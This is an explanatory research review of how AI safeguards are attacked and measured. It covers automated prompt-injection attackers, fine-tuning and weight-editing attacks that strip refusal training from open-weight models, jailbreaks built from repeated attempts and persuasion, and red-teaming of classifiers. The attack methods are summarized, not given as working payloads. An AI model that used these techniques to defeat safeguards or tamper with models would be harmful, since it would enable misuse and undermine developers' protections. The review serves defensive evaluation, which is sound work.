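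| Nine-round version, loop's last attacker | 1,005 | 7,337 | 28,296 | 26% |
| Vision transformer, adapted ring | 409 | 2,632 | 563 | 467% |

These shares can overstate how much compute the defense took. Of the 28,296 GPU-days behind the nine-round version, 21,681 went into ordinary training before the loop began. The loop itself, including the original attacker, used about 6,600. The 5% attacker used about 21% of that amount. The transformer's 467% is misleading in the other direction, because most of that attacker's training took place against a different program.

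Over the repeated rounds of attack and defense, training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist attacks took 282, about one eighteenth as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that resisting a known attack takes little compute and that finding new attacks is the bottleneck. They suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers can find attacks faster.

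### Loops for language models

AI developers now run similar loops against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. This attacker can try each draft on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text. OpenAI uses successful attacks to train new versions of the agent and to improve its other safeguards.

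The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. It can also read reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers, which should give it an advantage over outsiders. But OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the fixes, and expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of the same name, which OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in test environments kept out of training, and OpenAI found no loss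 of general ability.

The tests used new environments but the same attacker, GPT-Red, which had finished its own training before it supplied attacks for GPT-5.6. The 0.05% result therefore resembles the defended KataGo's results against an attacker from the previous round. Those results were also excellent, but new attackers then won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits. OpenAI did not report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

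OpenAI's loop may produce a more robust system than the one in Go. GPT-Red trained against many different defenders, while each Go attacker faced a single line of opponents. Its training also used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and its success against GPT-5.1 shows that it can find attacks that people miss. But the Go experiments don't let us estimate how much a broader and stronger attacker reduces the remaining weaknesses.

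Academic researchers are also trying to make the attackers in such loops more varied. *CoER* (2026) trains attacker and defender against current and past opponents, and starts the attacker from a diverse set of successful attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the two models in turn and also rewards the defender for its answers to harmless requests, so that it cannot do well by refusing everything.

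Language models can be tested in the way used for Go. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a separate prompt-injection attacker against each tested model, including the undefended versions. Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel was the same kind of test.

Outside tests of successive releases can also detect weaknesses that remain after a developer's fixes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports automated jailbreak attempts on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Under a method that searches over many rewritten prompts, Fable 5.1's exposure on child safety was less than half of Fable 5's. But one-shot persuasion, which took the fewest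 resources of any attack in the study, rose from 0.42% success against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

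## Can a model withstand fine-tuning that differs from the fine-tuning it was trained against?

OpenAI can retrain its models in response to a new attack because it runs them on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, alter the model, and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) calls this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

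The most common tampering attack is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Refusal training is easy to undo because it mostly teaches a model to withhold knowledge that the weights still contain.

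One way to make a safeguard last is adversarial training in which the simulated adversary fine-tunes the model instead of altering its inputs.

### How TAR simulates an attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is the best-known method of this kind. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied it mainly to dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons expertise, on which guessing scores 25%.

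TAR first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's internal activations toward random values when it processes text on the forbidden topic. Training on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities. On the biology questions, this safeguard lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then raised it back to 61.6% on average.

The second stage adds the simulated attacks. It repeats three steps 750 times:

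1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, for example on text about the forbidden topic.
2. The training program measures how much the attacked model has recovered, using a "tamper-resistance loss" that is low when the attack has failed.
3. The program returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less.

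The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here a(θ) denotes the weights that attack a produces from the starting weights θ, and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The retain loss combines the ordinary language-modeling loss on harmless text with a penalty for any drift in the model's internal activations on that text. This objective averages over simulated attacks, whereas the min-max formula for images uses a maximum. Even a perfect solution would therefore guarantee nothing about the worst fine-tuning run an attacker could find.

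The third step uses an approximate gradient, because an exact one would have to track how all 64 attack steps change when the starting weights change, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

TAR's approximation ignores how the attacked weight depends on the original weight. Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 1, and the attacker's loss is (θ − 3)². One attack step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4, where the slope of the loss is −3.2. TAR would use −3.2 as the slope with respect to the original weight. The exact slope is −2.56, because moving the original weight by 1 moves the attacked weight by only 0.8. Here the approximation has the right sign but is too large in magnitude. Over 64 steps in a large network, its direction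 could also be wrong.

### An attacker hampered only at the start

The obvious way to train for tamper resistance is to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the simulated attacker's loss spike in the first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the attack. Training had disrupted the start of the attack without making the knowledge hard to recover. Catastrophic overfitting is similar in that it lets an image classifier resist a one-step attack but not a longer one.

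They therefore chose a different loss, based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. With only four possible words, entropy would be 0 if the model were certain of one and about 1.39 if it gave each a 25% chance. Entropy has a maximum, whereas the attacker's loss can grow without limit. With the new loss, the simulated attacker made no progress at any step.

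### TAR's original tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning setups, which ran for 500 steps by default. The setups varied in data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Some used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. The table shows average accuracy after these attacks for TAR and for LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge.

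| WMDP topic | No defense | LLMU after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

The protection lasted well beyond the 64 steps in the inner loop. In one biology attack, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps, while the same attack overcame LLMU in fewer than 20. Simulating longer attacks during training made the protection last longer.

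The defense held up less well against other kinds of attack. One attacker fine-tuned the model on harmless text first and then on the forbidden topic. Accuracy on that topic rose to 58.7% when the defense had not been trained against this sequence, but only to 29.7% when it had. LoRA attacks also did better than most. Tamirisa and colleagues regard such gaps as fixable, since adding the missing attack to the inner loop of training worked.

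In an earlier version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to 28 attackers and to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They later found a bug that made the test attacks present their examples in orders the simulated attacks had already used. After they fixed it, the protection held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it varied from run to run. They also found that the supposedly harmless training text contained a good deal of forbidden material, so they trained new models without it.

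### The same attacks with five random seeds

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the TAR designers' code to repeat three of the original biology attacks on the corrected model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. The defended model's accuracy was about 25% before the attacks. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs restored accuracy to more than 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

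These runs lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't contradict the revised claim about 500 steps. But they show that the original results depended on luck. An attacker can keep the best of five attempts, so a test that runs each attack once is weak evidence that a defense would withstand that attacker.

To find out why some runs failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the size of the gradients. In the failed setups, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps, and the attacker's loss jumped then too. They suspect that these gradients caused huge updates that wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When they made the first updates smaller, the jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

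TAR's designers changed the loss function to avoid a defense that works only at the start of an attack. Qi and colleagues' diagnosis suggests that the finished model still relied partly on such a defense.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the defended model only on the text that TAR is supposed to leave unaffected, which should not teach it the forbidden topic. Its accuracy on the biology questions largely recovered anyway, so TAR probably had not removed the knowledge from the weights.

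Qi and colleagues also object to reporting an average over attackers. LoRA attacks largely defeated TAR in the original tests, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be just under 28%, which would hide the two successful attacks.

### Scrambled representations and self-destruction

RepNoise, a defense by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, doesn't simulate fine-tuning at all. It tries to give the attacker a bad starting point by minimizing

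$$L=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The noise term pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise in every layer. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, which is subtracted so that training makes those answers less likely.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended and undefended versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on up to 10,000 harmful examples. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model then scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. The defense also held against types of harm left out of its training if the examples came from the same dataset, but fine-tuning on a different dataset of harmful questions could break it.

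The code for these tests presented the examples in a fixed order, so the runs had no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the highest score at two of the three learning rates about matched the undefended model's. They also found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the harmful behavior. Rosati and colleagues, however, had reported that RepNoise could mitigate this kind of attack.

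Wang, Zhu and Wang took a different approach with SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones. SEAM trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size η against g_h changes the benign loss by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_h\cdot g_b$$

which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. If their product is −0.8 and the step size is 0.1, the loss on ordinary tasks rises by 0.08. Each step toward harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else.

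In tests by Wang and colleagues, who designed SEAM, weak attacks failed to make the model harmful, and strong ones destroyed its general ability. The strongest attack cut its average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%. They count SEAM as defeated if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%, and they report that none of their main attacks achieved this. But in another experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the remaining ones, and the weakest attack produced 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness under the same attack.

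SEAM's opposing gradients also depend on the weights at which the defender measured them. An attacker who also trains on ordinary tasks might move the model to weights where the gradients no longer conflict. Wang and colleagues tried several such attacks without success, but they list attacks that preserve the model's abilities as future work.

### The cost to ordinary abilities

A developer could make any model resist tampering by filling it with noise, so a defense also has to leave the model useful. RepNoise and SEAM did well on this measure in their designers' tests, losing about one percentage point or less on average. TAR did worse. Its designers reported an average loss of 10.6 points on general knowledge, and Qi and colleagues found much larger losses when they tested other skills:

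| Test | No defense | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The defended model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also refused fewer harmful requests on unrelated topics, possibly because the new training had overwritten some of its earlier refusal training.

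These losses also make the security results harder to interpret, because a low score on WMDP can mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only that it has trouble answering questions. An early TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions as chat messages and read its full answers. The corrected model no longer had this weakness but gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions much more often.

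### A broader search for attacks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests.

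Every model, including five with published defenses, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model defended with TAR scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues trained three models with TAR themselves, average harm fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not change on the other two.

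They also tested whether poor settings had caused the defenses to fail. They weakened one attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of its data, and tuned two defenses against it. One was Booster, which looks for weights that harmful fine-tuning changes less easily. Tuning reduced the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. After the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses.

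This benchmark mainly covers models with up to eight billion parameters and defenses based on refusal. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reasoned that an attacker who only wants to unlock knowledge the model already has may not need to train it. They tested versions of TAR and SEAM that make a model refuse harmful requests. One attack edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and another supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

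The direct edit was much more effective. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the attack success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 96% on another. Against TAR, the rate rose from 5% to 26% and from 4% to 62% on the same two sets. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the rates on the first set were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, so TAR did resist an attacker with one attempt.

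Kuo and colleagues then applied the usual remedy of adding the new attack to the inner loop. Practitioners call the direct edit abliteration, so the method is named abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). The table shows attack success rates for several defenses they compared on the same base model.

| Defense | After fine-tuning | After direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
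| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone helped against the edit it had simulated but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR helped most against fine-tuning. Combining them partly protected against both attacks, but each still succeeded on a large share of requests. TAR's 83% under the edit is far above its 26% in the first experiment, which suggests its resistance to the edit depends heavily on the setup.

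### What the defenders reply

The designers of these defenses stated many of the limits themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only fine-tuning by an attacker with limited computing power. Their claim therefore doesn't cover supplying the start of an answer or editing the model directly, although anyone who has the weights can do both. Rosati and colleagues wrote that higher learning rates, more data or a shift to different examples could defeat RepNoise. The results with new seeds are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the seeds changed only the order of the examples in attacks that the designers had already chosen.

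A second reply is that a defense can be useful if it increases the resources an attack requires. Rosati and colleagues define a workable defense as one that demands more training steps than the attacker can run, and Qi and colleagues accept that current methods may make attacks require more resources in some cases. The increase looks small so far. O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of 10,000 steps on models with about seven billion parameters, and each took roughly 17 hours on two graphics processors. Five runs of 1,000 steps on a similar model would probably take days at most. Once one attacker succeeds, they can also share the altered weights, so others don't need to repeat the work.

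### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The third reply is to change what the model learns in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the milder version, a small language model then checked flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

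The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology texts, more than ten times as much as the other defenses O'Brien and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, while Circuit Breakers, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. The difference makes sense if the other methods hide knowledge that a little training can uncover, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

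They also measured more carefully than usual. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, which never showed the model the options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance before the attacks.

This durability has limits too. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% as many as the 550 billion used to train the models, and an attacker with more text could teach the model more. The defenders also ran the attacks themselves. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found designers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last several hundred. The models were small by current standards, and filtering requires a developer to know in advance which subjects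 to remove.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can look up such passages may gain little from the model, since a person could read them directly.

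## Do tests with one message or one attempt predict what persistent attackers achieve?

An attacker who can't access a model's weights can still keep sending it messages. Many safety tests grade one answer to one message, which limits the attacker to a single turn (one message and its reply) and a single attempt. Success rates usually rise when testers relax either limit, because more turns let an attacker build up context step by step, and more attempts let the attacker start again in a new conversation without the earlier refusals.

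### Longer conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers chatted with defended versions of a small Llama 3 model. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per harmful request, far less than the thousands of hours developers now spend on expert testing. On three open-source defenses, the testers succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated single-message attacks combined. Nearly 92% of their successful conversations took more than one turn.

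Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human testers directly with the automated attacks. Besides having more turns, the testers could adjust how random the model's answers were, and they were limited by time rather than computing power. Two of the automated attacks, however, could read the model's weights. No group of testers was limited to one message, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the extra turns.

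*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length, because it compares single messages with longer conversations at one attempt each. The longer conversations still succeeded more often, even when each message looked harmless on its own. But a separate program wrote the single messages, so writing quality may account for some of the difference.

Published success rates for multi-turn attacks often also reflect extra attempts. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five automated attacks with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then again with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% under the tighter limits, while that of Crescendo, which moves a conversation gradually from harmless topics toward the forbidden one, stayed between 24% and 25%.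 The results also depended on the grader. Under the tighter limits, counting only successes that three graders agreed on, Crescendo scored higher than Chain of Attack, at 18.3% compared with 11.3%.

### Fresh attempts by an attacker who remembers

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures what an attacker gains from trying again. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a task while reading text that the attacker controls, such as an author's reply to the reviewers of a scientific paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and the replies to them, but the defender has no memory between rounds, so each round is a separate attempt rather than part of one long conversation.

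In the first round, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. Jain and colleagues reported a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in an earlier abstract for the conference ICML 2026.

In a separate test on three scenarios, all attackers had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, and those who couldn't won none.

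In another test on three scenarios, giving the defender a memory had the opposite effect, lowering the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The rate was 14.8% when the attacker also had instructions suited to a continuing conversation. A long conversation was safer here than the same number of attempts in fresh ones, perhaps because the defender could recognize a request it had already refused. An attacker who can open new sessions can avoid this.

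### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a test with one attempt per request will look reassuring, but the chance of at least one success is about 7% after 15 attempts, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500.

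Real attempts are not independent draws with the same p, mainly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose 95 of 100 requests never work and the other five work 10% of the time. The average is again 0.5%, but after 500 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on five of them, not 92. In general, when p varies between requests,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\;\ge\;\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

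More requests still fail after repeated attempts than the average p would suggest, so the measured curve falls below the formula's prediction. Similar attempts have the same effect. For example, if a model always picks its most likely next word, sending the same message again gains almost nothing.

An attacker who learns succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, attackers succeeded in the first round in 0.32% of battles. From that rate, the formula predicts success in 4.7% of battles within 15 rounds, but the attackers reached 11.4%.

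Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model in 2026, gives results for injections that people had found in a competition. It also describes a coding test in which an attacking program, optimized against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, had 200 attempts at each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

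| Model and test | Single-attempt rate | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, known injections | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, known injections | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, known injections | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 5, coding test | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67.5% |

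All the measured rates are below the formula's predictions. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In each of the other 27, all 200 attempts failed. The success rate per attempt, 0.56%, badly understates what a persistent attacker could do, while the formula overstates it by a factor of two.

### Curves up to 10,000 attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured success rates over many more attempts, on models that are now old. The attack makes small random changes to a request and sends it again until the model gives a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With 100 altered versions of each request, the success rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Across three models, trying 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22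 times as often as sending the unaltered request 500 times.

The success rate after N attempts approximately followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{success rate})\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

A curve of this form through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts. On that curve, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds about 21 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 16. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast success at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

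Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why this curve looks so unlike the formula for independent attempts. Each request, taken alone, does follow the formula. The power law appears only in the average, because some requests have a tiny p and hold out for thousands of attempts. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average share of requests still unbroken after k attempts would be

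$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 99 attempts, 1% of requests would still have failed every time. If every request had a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, almost none would still have failed after 20. The results for a small Llama model in Hughes and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Its success rate rose faster than a power law, and every request eventually worked, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

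In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a true power law. In Biroli's model, b slowly increases with the number of attempts, so the remaining requests succeed faster than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli fitted the model's five parameters on up to 100 attempts and could then predict results at 10,000. If this is right, a developer who extrapolates a fixed power law will underestimate a very persistent attacker. But the experiments covered small open language models, and most of the experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of a request, which an outside customer can't do.

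Long runs of attempts also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of refusals as harmful, the formula gives a 92% chance of at least one false success in 500 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which repeating unaltered requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time under a check that only looked for refusal phrases. A stricter grader put the rate at 50%, and an informal reading by hand suggested 42%. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves to avoid this problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends also counting how many of the N answers differ from one another, since repeats of the same answer are not really separate attempts.

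### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

Anthropic describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they want to attack, and they are more likely to be noticed if they keep trying. This argument works best for someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot from a single account.

It works less well for prompt injection. An attacker who plants an injection on a public web page gets a new attempt, without extra effort, whenever an agent reads the page. If the injection works 0.5% of the time and 1,000 agents read it, five will follow it on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

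### Static and adaptive attacks on the same models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study mentioned earlier, Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Franco ran static and adaptive attacks using the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table shows successes as a share of attempts.

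| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive message, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Rewriting after each refusal (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Search over many rewritten prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

An attempt is not the same thing in all these rates. For the static disguises, it is a single message, and each request went out in six disguises. For the search, it is a whole search. Even counted per request, the static disguises succeeded at most 1.0% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, far less often than the search.

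Slightly over half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step. Franco concludes that deeper searching gains the attacker little. But each search stopped after three steps, so the experiment doesn't show what a hundred steps would achieve.

### Robustness from one version to the next

Persuasion accounts for most of the decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive message worked almost as well as the search. A test with one message and one attempt could therefore have caught this decline if the message had been written to persuade the model and not just to disguise the request.

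The differences under the search are harder to interpret because Fable 5 often gave no answer. In the two attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of attempts, Opus 4.8 to 91.0% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% in the same order.

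Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised its figures. That can't fully explain the decline, because Fable 5.1 resisted the search better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. But nobody has rerun the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree. The order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depended on that number, and Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two judges were enough.

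*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that the same release resisted prompt injection better but was slightly less safe on single-turn requests.

Robustness also varies with the kind of work a model does. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

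Anthropic's later figures vary just as much. Injections succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 in the coding test but in 29.7% when it operated a web browser. In the browser test, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. However, the attacker had only ten attempts at each scenario, compared with 200 in the coding test.

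## What does it show when safeguards survive thousands of hours of red-teaming?

Developers often report how many hours of red-teaming a safeguard has survived. Red-teamers play the part of attackers and try to break a system. If hundreds of them spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, similar attackers are unlikely to succeed often. But this is only weak evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against more skilled attackers or anyone with a new method.

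### Who attacks the system

A company's staff know how its safeguards are designed and can run automated attackers against them. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic described an attacking program that had 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task and could go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media, the program succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

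Companies also engage outside firms to test their safeguards. One firm sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, some plain and some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The attacks were static, so this result is weaker evidence than the 400-turn test.

A bug bounty pays people for what they find. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released.

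Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British testers look for new attacks, report them to the company and help fix the weaknesses.

### The first test of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually detailed public record of red-teaming. They are separate language models that monitor a conversation and block content on a few dangerous topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the answer as the model wrote it.

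The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Language models generated training examples for each category, and the developers then translated and rephrased them to add variety. Another language model served as the simulated adversary, generating new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.

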